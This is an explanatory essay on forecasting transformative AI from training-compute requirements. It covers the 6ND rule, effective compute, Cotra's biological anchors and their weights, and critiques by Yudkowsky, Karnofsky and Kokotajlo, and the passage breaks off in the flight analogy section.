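# Estimating the Training Compute for Transformative AI: System Designs Compared with Brain Analogies

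## What is being estimated, and in what units

Training-compute forecasts try to estimate when very powerful AI will arrive by working out how much computation a developer would need to train it. Computation suits this purpose better than most inputs to AI because its price has followed fairly steady trends and, as the research group Epoch AI points out, it has a standard unit, which data and algorithms lack. A forecaster who knows how much computation a sufficiently powerful system needs can work out roughly when some company could pay for it. Nobody has trained such a system, so forecasters have to estimate the figure from indirect evidence, and much of the disagreement is over which evidence to trust. Some base their estimates on the human brain or the history of evolution. Others sketch a system that engineers could build with a stated amount of computation and ask whether it would be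 powerful enough.

### The target

Most of these forecasts aim at transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term comes from Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. TAI is defined by its effects on the world, so an AI could lack most human abilities and still qualify if it were good enough at the few that matter. One of Karnofsky's examples is a system that analyses the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technology as much as the industrial revolution did.

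That definition leaves much to judgement, so Karnofsky added a more detailed one. A system meets it by fitting any of three descriptions. It could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages. Or it could be a technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition itself.

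Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, is defined by its abilities. Karnofsky quotes a definition of AGI as a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. Such a machine would very likely be transformative, but a transformative system need not be that general. Full automation of the economy is a stricter target than either, because it requires machines to do everything that people now do for pay, including physical work.

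Some papers define TAI differently. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines it as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. That puts TAI somewhat above AGI, the reverse of Karnofsky's order, though the paper quotes Karnofsky's definition as if it meant the same thing. The expert survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) set the threshold at replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. Even the two that mention the industrial revolution don't specify what a comparable change would look like.

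Within a single forecast, the choice of definition may not affect the numbers much. The best-known forecast, Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), concerns a "transformative model", a single trained model that would change the world as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did if many copies of it were run. Epoch AI, in its summary of the report, suspects that a somewhat different definition would have led to the same biological quantities. The definition matters more when comparing forecasts, because two people who agree on everything about AI should still give a later date for the automation of all work than for the automation of half of it.

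### Counting computation

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. It is an amount, whereas a chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s according to *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of automation. Running continuously for a year, it would perform about 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

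Forecasters compare such numbers in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. 10^32 is six OOMs larger than 10^26, which is a factor of a million, and 12 OOMs is a factor of a trillion. A factor of two is only 0.3 OOMs, so a rule of thumb that is off by about 20% makes little difference.

The rule that nearly everyone uses applies to transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training the model predicts each token from those before it, and the training program then adjusts the parameters so that the right token becomes likelier. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the cost. Making the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per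 parameter, so 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Working backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much, another 4. The total is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, N was 174.6 billion and D was 300 billion. This makes 6ND equal to 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, the figure given in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model. Ten H100s at full speed could do this much computation in a year, though real training runs never reach full speed. The calculation ignores attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in its input. According to the GPT-3 paper, attention typically accounted for less than 10% of the total compute for the models it covered, but the share grows with the length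 of text a model takes in at once.

A small model can take more compute to train than a much larger one if it is trained on enough tokens. *ÜberWeb* (2026) applies the rule to Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and gets 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is nearly three times the figure for GPT-3, which has more than forty times as many parameters. Many recent models send each token through only part of the network (a "mixture of experts"), and for these N should count only the parameters used on a given token. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token. It was trained on 17 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion parameters would overestimate this by a factor of about thirty.

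Developers now also train their models with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own attempts at a problem and learns from their scores. Each token takes more compute this way because the model has to generate it first. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2N for generating the token, 2N for running the same text through a reference copy of the model, and 6N for learning from it, for a total of 10N, or 8N without the reference copy.

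Running a finished model takes far less computation than training it. Each token needs only a forward pass, which takes 2N FLOP, or about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP for GPT-3. The computation used to train GPT-3 could therefore run it over some 900 billion tokens, three times as many as it was trained on. *GATE* describes training as a fixed cost and running as a recurring one, because a developer pays for the parameters once and can then copy them freely, but pays for computation at every use. A company that can afford to train a transformative model is thus likely to have the hardware to run many copies of it, and Cotra's definition depends on someone doing so.

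Running compute can substitute for training compute up to a point. A model may reason for longer, or make many attempts at a problem and keep the best. *GATE* assumes that one to two OOMs of extra running compute are worth about one OOM of training compute. At the less favourable end of that range, a model trained with 10^30 FLOP and given a hundred times the usual running compute would perform like one trained with 10^31 FLOP. This substitution stops working after a few OOMs, and further gains then require a larger training run. Any estimate of the training compute for a transformative system therefore assumes a certain amount of running compute per task.

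### Why a requirement needs a year

The training requirement is the FLOP needed to train a transformative system with the algorithms of a stated year. The number means little without the year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, attributes this algorithmic progress to better data as well as better algorithms. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that by 2019 a newer network could match the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, with about 44 times less training compute. A correct 2012 estimate of the compute needed for that performance would have been more than one and a half orders of magnitude too high by 2019. Cotra therefore estimates "2020 training FLOP requirements" and handles later improvements separately.

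Effective compute is the usual way of handling them. It multiplies the physical FLOP of a training run by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year:

effective compute = physical FLOP × efficiency gain since the base year

If algorithms have become 100 times as efficient since 2020, a training run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 10^28 FLOP in 2020 terms. A forecaster could instead leave the run at 10^26 and lower the requirement a hundredfold, which would give the same forecast date, but doing both would count the progress twice.

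The adjustment for algorithmic progress is now too large to leave out, because someone tracking physical FLOP alone would have missed most of the recent growth in capabilities. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) reports that algorithmic progress has dominated that growth, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, who led the work behind the 6ND rule, is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

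Still, effective compute reduces algorithmic progress to a single multiplier. *GATE* lists this among its own limitations, since an improvement may help large training runs more than small ones, or the reverse. The rate of progress also depends on the task. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), cites later research in which the apparent rate varied by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Published rates range from a halving of the compute needed every 9 to 16 months, in the studies that *GATE* draws on, to about a sixfold gain each year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). No rate can yet be measured for transformative AI itself. Cotra noted that, because no one has trained a transformative model, researchers can reduce the compute it would need only indirectly, by improving at other things and hoping that the gains carry over.

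### From a requirement to a date

Nearly all the forecasts share one structure. They set a training requirement against a projection of the effective compute that the largest training run could use, which is the product of what developers will spend, how many FLOP a dollar buys, and how far algorithms have improved. The forecast date is the year in which the available compute reaches the requirement. Cotra's report works this way, and so does Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, though it gets its requirement from an entirely different source. If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, the date follows from one line:

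years = log(requirement ÷ present compute) ÷ log(yearly growth)

In an invented example, training transformative AI requires 10^33 FLOP with today's algorithms, and the largest run today uses 10^26, so the gap is seven orders of magnitude (OOMs). Each year, spending doubles, a dollar buys 1.4 times as many FLOP, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of 2 × 1.4 × 3 = 8.4 a year, or 0.92 OOMs, and the gap closes in 7 / 0.92 = 7.6 years.

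Now suppose the forecaster has one of the inputs wrong. If the true requirement is a thousand times higher, at 10^36, the wait grows by about three years, to 10.8. If the requirement is right but algorithms improve only 1.3-fold a year, growth drops to 3.6-fold a year and the wait grows by nearly five years, to 12.5. The growth rates therefore deserve at least as much suspicion as the requirement, though people tend to argue about the requirement because it is stranger and more interesting.

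Nobody knows the requirement even to within a few OOMs, so forecasters state it as a probability distribution. The probability that TAI is affordable by a given year is the share of the distribution at or below the effective compute available in that year. In the invented case, suppose the forecaster spreads the probability evenly over the OOMs from 10^27 to 10^39. After four years, effective compute has reached about 10^29.7, so the probability is 22%. It reaches the midpoint, 10^33, after 7.6 years, which is the median date.

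Real forecasts also let compute growth slow down, since spending on a training run cannot grow faster than the economy forever (Cotra caps it at 1% of the GDP of the largest country). Once growth slows, the upper end of the distribution may stay out of reach for a very long time, and the simple formula no longer applies there. Even present compute is partly a guess. According to Kaplan, public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high.

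The date marks when a developer could afford the training run, which may not be when TAI arrives. Regulation or a missing ingredient other than compute could delay TAI, and a cheaper route could bring it sooner. Epoch AI describes training one enormous model as an unusually brute-force approach, and therefore treats the date when it becomes affordable as a "soft upper bound" on the arrival of TAI.

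Researchers estimate the requirement in four main ways. With biological anchors, they base it on a quantity in nature, such as the computation that a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. In design-based estimates, they describe a system that engineers could build, count its compute and judge whether it would be transformative. With scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's errors on text from its size, data and compute, they estimate how much training would bring those errors down to a level that matters. In the fourth approach, they start from the tasks that present systems can do and estimate how much additional effective compute systems would need to do the rest.

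## Estimates anchored to the brain, a human lifetime and evolution

For a long time the human brain was the only known system that could do the work expected of a transformative model, so forecasters used it to estimate how much computation that work takes. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil estimated how fast the brain computes and then worked out when a computer of that speed would be cheap. Such forecasts tended to put AGI between 2010 and 2030, as Cotra recalled in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 podcast interview that shares its title with the 2019 expert survey. She thinks they left out most of the computation required. A computer as fast as the brain is little use without the right program, and in machine learning developers have to find that program by training. Cotra's 2020 report therefore starts from the brain's speed, as the older forecasts did, and then estimates how much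 computation the training would take.

### The brain's computation

The figure for the brain comes from Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) tried to estimate what computing speed would be enough to do the brain's tasks, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods.

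Carlsmith trusts the mechanistic method most. It adds up the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job machines can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. The limit method calculates an upper bound from the brain's energy supply and Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Carlsmith also mentions a method based on how much information the brain's parts can exchange, but he did not vet its estimates.

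The main mechanistic calculation is simple enough to do by hand. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each passes a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second, and handling a signal takes perhaps 1 to 10 FLOP. Multiplying the low ends together gives 10^13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ends gives 2 × 10^16. Neurons may also do complicated internal processing, but the brain has about a thousand synapses per neuron, so each neuron's processing would have to require more than a thousand times as much computation as a synapse's to dominate the total. People who object to the estimate usually suspect that it misses a lot of computation elsewhere in the brain. Carlsmith examined many possible sources of this extra computation and found most of them implausible.

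Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s, about the speed of one H100 chip, would more likely than not be enough to perform the brain's tasks, and that there is less than a 10% chance they require more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus on this, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers. He also assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough.

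Cotra next estimates how much computation a transformative model would need to run, compared with a brain. The model would not need all of the brain's abilities, which might save about one OOM, but human designs tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. Eyes see in finer detail than cameras and take less energy to make. Solar panels convert sunlight better than leaves do but cost far more to manufacture. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared several such pairs and found the human designs roughly one to three OOMs worse in energy use. Cotra settles on a net increase of one OOM, with wide uncertainty, which gives 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. For a model that reads text, that amount is about three or four words.

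Without an adjustment of this kind, the estimate would be the same in any year. A forecaster in 1960 could have used the synapse argument to reach the same 10^15, even though the programs of 1960 were far worse than those of 2020. Cotra admits that in 2010 she could not have told whether the right increase was one OOM or half of one. She therefore made the distribution wide enough that ten years of algorithmic progress either way would hardly matter. Her other check was to compare programs with animals, which Rohin Shah describes in a summary posted under her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, used about as much computation as a bee's brain, and Cotra thought it reasonable to call the two about equally sophisticated. This check is very loose, because there is no common scale for measuring the sophistication of bees and StarCraft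 programs.

### Parameters, data and horizon length

To estimate training compute from the compute needed to run the model, Cotra needs to know how many parameters the model has and how much data it takes to train them. Most neural networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter per input. She expects a model working at human speed to process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second, because synapses fire and people speak, read and react at about that rate. A model that runs on 10^16 FLOP per subjective second would then have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Her median is 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain and about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3.

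Larger models need more data, and Cotra assumes a power law:

data points = K × P^α

where P is the number of parameters, and K and α are constants. Theoretical results suggest that α is about 1, so that doubling the parameters doubles the data. Measurements vary. By Shah's account, the language-model results of Kaplan and colleagues imply 0.37 or 0.74, depending on the measure, and another study, covering a wider range of problems, found 1.39. Cotra chose a median of 0.8, at which a model ten times larger needs about six times as much data.

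It is much less clear what counts as a data point. A language model guesses a token and finds out at once whether it was right. A program learning StarCraft may play for ten minutes before it finds out whether it won, and a student who spends an hour on a hard problem before looking up the answer gets one signal for the hour. Horizon length is the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, that a model needs before it gets one useful training signal. (It is not the "time horizon" that evaluators now report, which is the length of the tasks an AI can complete.) A long horizon makes training expensive because the model has to run the whole time to produce a single data point. Putting this together gives

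training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the FLOP per subjective second and H is the horizon length. This has the same shape as the 6ND rule, a cost per data point multiplied by a number of data points.

Noisy feedback also raises the amount of data needed, but Cotra treated it separately from the horizon. She assumed that future tasks would be about as noisy as present ones, but she could not assume that the horizon would stay the same, because it was already growing. It was about seven seconds for programs that played Atari games in 2015 and five to ten minutes for those that played Dota and StarCraft in 2020.

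In the medium-horizon anchor, for example, the horizon ranges from 17 minutes to about 12 days, with a median of 8.8 hours (3.2 × 10^4 seconds).

- Brain: 10^15 FLOP/s
- Model: ten times as much, or 10^16 FLOP per subjective second
- Parameters: about a thirtieth of that number, or 3 × 10^14
- Data points for a model of that size: about 10^13
- Cost of one data point: 10^16 × 3.2 × 10^4 = 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP
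- Total: 3.2 × 10^20 × 10^13 = 3.2 × 10^33 FLOP

Cotra's median for this anchor is 3 × 10^34, about ten times higher. The figure of 10^13 data points is Shah's, and he suspects the gap arises because he multiplied medians, while Cotra's model uses full probability distributions. A different value of K may also contribute. In another example, Cotra sets K at 1,700, which would give 6.5 × 10^14 data points here and a total of 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Her median lies between this total and the one based on Shah's figure, within one OOM of each, which is good agreement for this method.

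### Short, medium and long horizons

Cotra calls horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and finds anything from one second to several years plausible. Her argument for a long horizon starts from how much experience neural networks need in order to learn. AlphaStar trained on the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, whereas professional players practise for a few years. A transformative model would have to pick up a new job or an unfamiliar research field about as quickly as a person does. Cotra doubts that researchers can write a training algorithm that efficient by hand, since the standard one, stochastic gradient descent, has not become dramatically more data-efficient in decades of use. She expects them to use meta-learning instead, which means training a model to be a good learner. Natural selection seems to have produced good learners in the human lineage, and its training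 signal was whether an animal reproduced, which came about once a generation. If meta-learning works similarly, one data point could take months or years of experience.

Cotra suggests that meta-learning had little success before 2020 because training was too expensive. She estimates that training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $200 million at 2020 prices, assuming a horizon of one hour and a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size. Nobody would have spent that much on a video-game learner. The lack of results therefore fits her framework, but it fits equally well with the view that meta-learning doesn't work.

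There are also reasons to expect a shorter horizon. People can immediately reward behaviour that they know will help later, as parents praise children for brushing their teeth. A model could learn short steps of reasoning one at a time and then chain them together. What it learns on short tasks may carry over to longer ones, as the rules of arithmetic apply to bigger numbers. The long-range part of a task may also be simple enough to learn from a few examples.

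How far these shortcuts lower the average horizon depends heavily on the mix of training data. Cotra tried a simple model in which developers use a fraction q of the data on the shortest timescale, the same fraction of what remains on the next, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. The value of q is unknown, and this range alone changes the training requirement by more than five OOMs. In the 2021 interview, Cotra said that nobody had studied horizon length directly. She suggested training a model on a puzzle game whose levels take a good player an hour, with no feedback until the end, to see whether the compute it needs fits an hour-long horizon or a much shorter one.

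Without such evidence, she divides the range into three parts of three OOMs each and makes each part an anchor. The short-horizon anchor runs from 1 second to 17 minutes and has a median of 10^31 FLOP. It would be right if most training compute went into learning to predict what comes next, and other skills needed little extra. Several researchers told Cotra they found this plausible, and she gives the anchor a weight of 20%. Each weight is her probability that the anchor describes the lowest-compute training run that would work with 2020 algorithms.

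Cotra gave the largest weight, 30%, to the medium-horizon anchor, at 3 × 10^34. She thought the shortcuts could well reduce a natural horizon of several months by two or three orders of magnitude, and that a reduction of five or six was less likely.

The long-horizon anchor covers horizons of about 12 days to 32 years and has a median of 10^38 FLOP. It applies if no shortcut works, in which case the model would have to run at thousands of times human speed or training would take too long. Cotra considers this anchor the "naive default" and rather conservative. She thinks there is about an 80% chance that this much compute or less would suffice, but she gives the long-horizon anchor itself a weight of only 15% because she thinks less compute would probably be enough.

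### The genome, a lifetime and evolution

For the genome anchor, Cotra keeps the assumption that the model runs on 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and a horizon of 1 to 32 years, but sets the number of parameters at 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The rationale is that natural selection searched among compact genomes that code for large brains, a far smaller space than that of all possible large brains. A model with so few parameters needs far fewer data points, so the median estimate of training compute falls to 3 × 10^33 FLOP despite the long horizon.

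Cotra is sceptical that researchers could soon design a network like this, because each parameter would have to do millions of times more work than in ordinary networks. She finds the anchor more believable as a guess at how much of an ordinary network's training data must be long-horizon. But the mouse genome is about as large as the human one, so on that reading the video-game learner should have cost only two or three million dollars to train. Nobody had managed it, which is some evidence against that reading too. She gives the anchor a weight of 10%.

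The lifetime anchor needs no assumption about model size. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP, only ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar. Cotra raises this by three orders of magnitude, partly because existing models needed many lifetimes of experience, about 100 of reading for GPT-3 and 10,000 of play for AlphaStar. Babies may also be born with a head start, such as a feel for faces or for how objects move. Finally, a lifetime of learning is more like making a device than running one, and Christiano found human designs three to five orders of magnitude worse than natural ones on manufacturing cost.

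The result, 10^27 FLOP, was close to what a large company could already afford in 2020. AlphaStar had cost about $1 million to train, and Cotra reasoned that if a few hundred or a few thousand times as much money could buy a transformative model, some company would already have built one. So for every anchor she removed all probability below 10^23 FLOP and reduced it between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution, compared with 10% of the short-horizon one and less than 5% of the others. The lifetime median rose to 10^28, and she gave the adjusted lifetime distribution a weight of 5%. People who expected transformative AI within a few years complained that this all but ruled out their view in advance. Cotra conceded that it "sort of" did, though not absolutely.

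For the evolution anchor, Cotra adds up the computation in all animal nervous systems over the roughly 10^16 seconds (about 600 million years) since neurons appeared. She assumes that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm, 10^4 FLOP/s. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10^41 FLOP. Today's humans together perform about as much computation as the world's nematodes, but humans did not exist for most of that period.

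Researchers could surely run a more efficient search than natural selection did, because they could use much smaller populations and measure ability more cleanly than survival does. Cotra still left the median at 10^41, partly for simplicity and partly to account for things she might not have counted, such as the precursors of neurons. She calls this "an easy fudge". Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) later reviewed criticisms of the figure in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* and derived an alternative from thermodynamics.

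The evolution anchor gets 10% of the probability, and the final 10% goes to the possibility that even this much computation would not be enough with 2020 algorithms. Cotra thinks 25% would be defensible for that possibility but sees no good argument for 50%. Training AlphaStar took less computation than evolution did in a single second, but produced something far more capable than the tiny jellyfish-like creatures in which neurons first appeared.

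### The combined distribution

| Anchor | What sets the training compute | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain computation to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, one signal per 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | One parameter per byte of the genome, one signal per 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, one signal per 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
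| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, one signal per 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brain computation since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | not estimated | 10% |

Epoch AI counts four anchors rather than six because it treats the three neural-network anchors as one. Its summary also swaps the weights for the short and long horizons.

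The weighted mixture has a median near 10^35 FLOP, about 300 billion times the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3. Cotra estimates that it spans about 22 orders of magnitude, and *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* finds non-negligible probability from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP. Cotra combined the mixture with her projections of spending, hardware prices and algorithms to get a median date of about 2050, but algorithms have since improved far faster than she assumed.

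Cotra calls the weights the "most subjective and fraught" part of the exercise, and most of her critics argued about them rather than the anchors. To test how much the weights mattered, she tried weighting every anchor equally, and then using only the three neural-network anchors. Neither change had much effect on the probability that a transformative model would become affordable within 30 years, but equal weights considerably changed the probabilities for the next five and ten years. Open Philanthropy cared most about these near-term probabilities because it wanted to know whether transformative AI could plausibly arrive soon.

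### How much of this is biology

The estimate draws less on biology than the name "biological anchors" suggests. Biology supplies the brain's computing speed, the length of a human childhood and youth, the size of the genome, the number of animals and years for the evolution anchor, and the generation times behind the long horizons. The ratio of computation to parameters, the scaling of data with model size, and the training runs that Cotra used to adjust the lifetime figure come from machine learning. Cotra used her own judgement to set the tenfold increase for the model, the boundaries between horizons and all the weights. As Epoch AI observes, the three neural-network anchors, which carry 65% of the weight, don't correspond to any biological process. They estimate how much compute it would take to train an artificial network as good as a brain.

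Even so, the brain's speed matters a lot. In the neural-network anchors, a higher speed raises both the computation per data point and the amount of data needed, because a faster model also has more parameters. If the brain's computation were ten times Carlsmith's estimate, these anchors would rise by a factor of about 60, while the lifetime and genome anchors would rise only tenfold. Cotra considers the brain's speed the most important number in her model, since every anchor uses it in some way. But horizon length can vary by nine orders of magnitude and, unlike the brain's speed, had never been measured for anything resembling a transformative task.

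Biology alone gives two figures that are 17 orders of magnitude apart. A person learns to be a productive adult with about 10^24 FLOP of brain computation, and evolution took about 10^41 FLOP to produce a brain that can learn so quickly. The training requirement might be near the lower figure if researchers could write down an infant's learning algorithm, or near the upper one if they had to repeat evolution's search. Cotra had to rely on evidence from machine learning and her own judgement to place most of the probability in the middle of this range. Neither figure is a strict limit because, as Carlsmith points out, the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way.

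Cotra defends the method on the grounds that the alternatives are vaguer. One person might conclude from AI's record that it has automated 0.1% of jobs and expect the rest to take a thousand years, while another sees that it has mastered vision and language and expects the rest in a couple of years. FLOP at least gives them a common scale to argue on. In the interview she put her own uncertainty at something like 10 to 80 years, whereas a fair survey of such impressions might leave anything from one year to a thousand. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* disputes that the report narrows the range much. It starts from a prior view that AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away and finds little in the report to change that.

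For every anchor, Cotra also has to assume that machine learning is either about as efficient as the brain or evolution, or less efficient by a factor she can estimate. Her factors are 10 for running a model, 1,000 for a lifetime of learning and 1 for evolution. She bases them on comparisons such as cameras with eyes, a few training runs from around 2019, and a good deal of guesswork. Critics of the method mostly doubt that any such factor exists.

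## Whether biology can tell us what a machine needs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks the whole comparison is a mistake. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue with imagined versions of earlier forecasters and of Open Philanthropy, uses electricity as its main example. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but being able to supply a computer with 20 watts doesn't make AGI possible, because we know that chips and neurons use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently. He argues that comparing FLOP seems more sensible only because nobody knows how the brain uses its computation or how the first AGI will.

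The example is a little unfair, because the electricity a task takes depends heavily on the hardware, whereas the number of operations depends on the task and the method. There is therefore more reason to expect brains and computers to use similar numbers of operations than similar amounts of electricity. But Yudkowsky also has specific reasons to expect the number of operations to differ. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain must spread its work over billions of cells, while a chip can perform a billion steps a second, one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one without extra operations, but the reverse is often impossible. Synapses are also noisy, so precise arithmetic takes many of them. Yudkowsky is confident that someone who really understood intelligence could build it with fewer FLOP/s than the brain uses.

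The computation needed to build AGI depends on what its builders know. Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computation is available, the state of knowledge about AI, and how much computation AGI would require at each state of knowledge. Forecasters have a good graph of available computation but nothing comparable for the other two.

### The earlier forecasts

Yudkowsky examines Moravec's forecast most closely. In 1988 Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that the brain performs about 10^13 operations a second, and predicted that supercomputers would reach this speed around 2010, bringing strong AI. The hardware arrived in 2008, but Moravec was wrong about how AI would use it. In 1988 most AI programs did little or no training, and nobody had reason to expect that developers would one day use millions of times more computation to train a system than to run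 it. As late as 2007, the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models because researchers had no standard way to turn more computation into better results.

Later forecasters corrected the mistake by counting the computation that evolution had used, and Cotra corrected it by counting the computation needed to train a brain-sized network. Yudkowsky thinks each of them replaced one biological number with another and kept the bad assumption. He also finds it suspicious that Cotra's median was 30 years away, since there is an old joke, credited to Charles Platt, that strong AI is always 30 years away.

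This is harsh on Moravec. Astral Codex Ten puts current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. If that range is right, 2010 was a respectable guess in 1988, and Karnofsky has defended it on similar grounds. But being only a couple of decades out doesn't show that Moravec's method was sound. He left out training, which made his date too early, and nobody can say which other errors happened to offset that one.

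Yudkowsky's argument about new methods is easier to check. Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the required compute every two or three years. He says that applying this rate backwards implies that a programmer with the techniques of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, by using 8 to 16 times as much computation. In 2006 researchers could hardly train a network more than a few layers deep. Progress sometimes makes possible what no amount of computation could have achieved before, and Yudkowsky expected more such advances well before 2050.

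According to Astral Codex Ten, no such shift had happened by early 2026, and the scaling laws had mostly held. Yudkowsky had guessed that a GPT-style network scaled up to brain size would level off at about GPT-4's ability. Nobody has trained a network that large, so his guess is strictly untested, but newer networks much smaller than that are now well past GPT-4.

Yudkowsky's prediction about compute requirements was more accurate. He named mixture-of-experts as an example of a modest change that could invalidate Cotra's estimates, though he didn't expect it to succeed. Many leading models now use it, and the required compute has been falling about threefold a year, or halving roughly every eight months. Improvements to familiar methods reduced the requirement much faster than Cotra assumed. Yudkowsky had predicted that it would fall, but he expected a new paradigm to be the cause.

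### Bounding the date

Karnofsky concedes many of these weaknesses. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees that the method assumes developers would train one enormous model by brute-force trial and error, and that computation would be the only obstacle. He expects neither to be true. He guesses that narrow systems will prove useful, attract money and data, and gradually broaden until some combination of them automates enough of science. He uses the anchors to argue that even brute-force training will be affordable by some year, and that somebody will probably have found that approach or a better one by then.

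Cotra projects that by 2060 developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take a very large amount of computation to attempt even once. By 2100, they could afford as much computation as all animals in history have performed. Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI at about 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. For 2036, he said at least 10%, and had little sympathy for estimates above 50%. These estimates partly reflect his view of the burden of proof. He would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. On most topics he would translate that as 60 to 65%, but he chose a lower number here because the claim is such a large one.

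An upper bound based on the brain holds if the compute-heavy route would work, even if AGI doesn't use computation as a brain does. Yudkowsky doubts that the route would work, which is why his guess about GPT levelling off matters so much. On this point the evidence since 2021 favours Karnofsky. But we can't derive a median from an upper bound, because the true requirement may lie anywhere below it. Cotra still treated her distribution as a rough central estimate. She reasoned that ignoring routes that need less compute made her dates too late, that ignoring obstacles other than compute made them too early, and that it was unclear which effect was larger.

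Yudkowsky's opposing argument faces a similar difficulty. If the anchors carry almost no information, he can't also use them to show that Cotra's dates are too late. He admits this in the dialogue and separates the two claims. He argues that the method provides very little information about timing, and he bases his view that her dates are too late on independent reasoning.

### What flight says about brain size

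Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) defends a limited use of the brain as a yardstick. In the late nineteenth century, a sceptic could have listed many things that birds did and inventors couldn't explain, such as soaring for hours without flapping or steering without crashing. An optimist could have replied that the key was an engine's power-to-weight ratio, and that once engines matched bird muscle, inventors would work out the rest within a few years. Kokotajlo had this hunch before seeing any data. A research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected figures for engines of the period, and powered flight had arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle.

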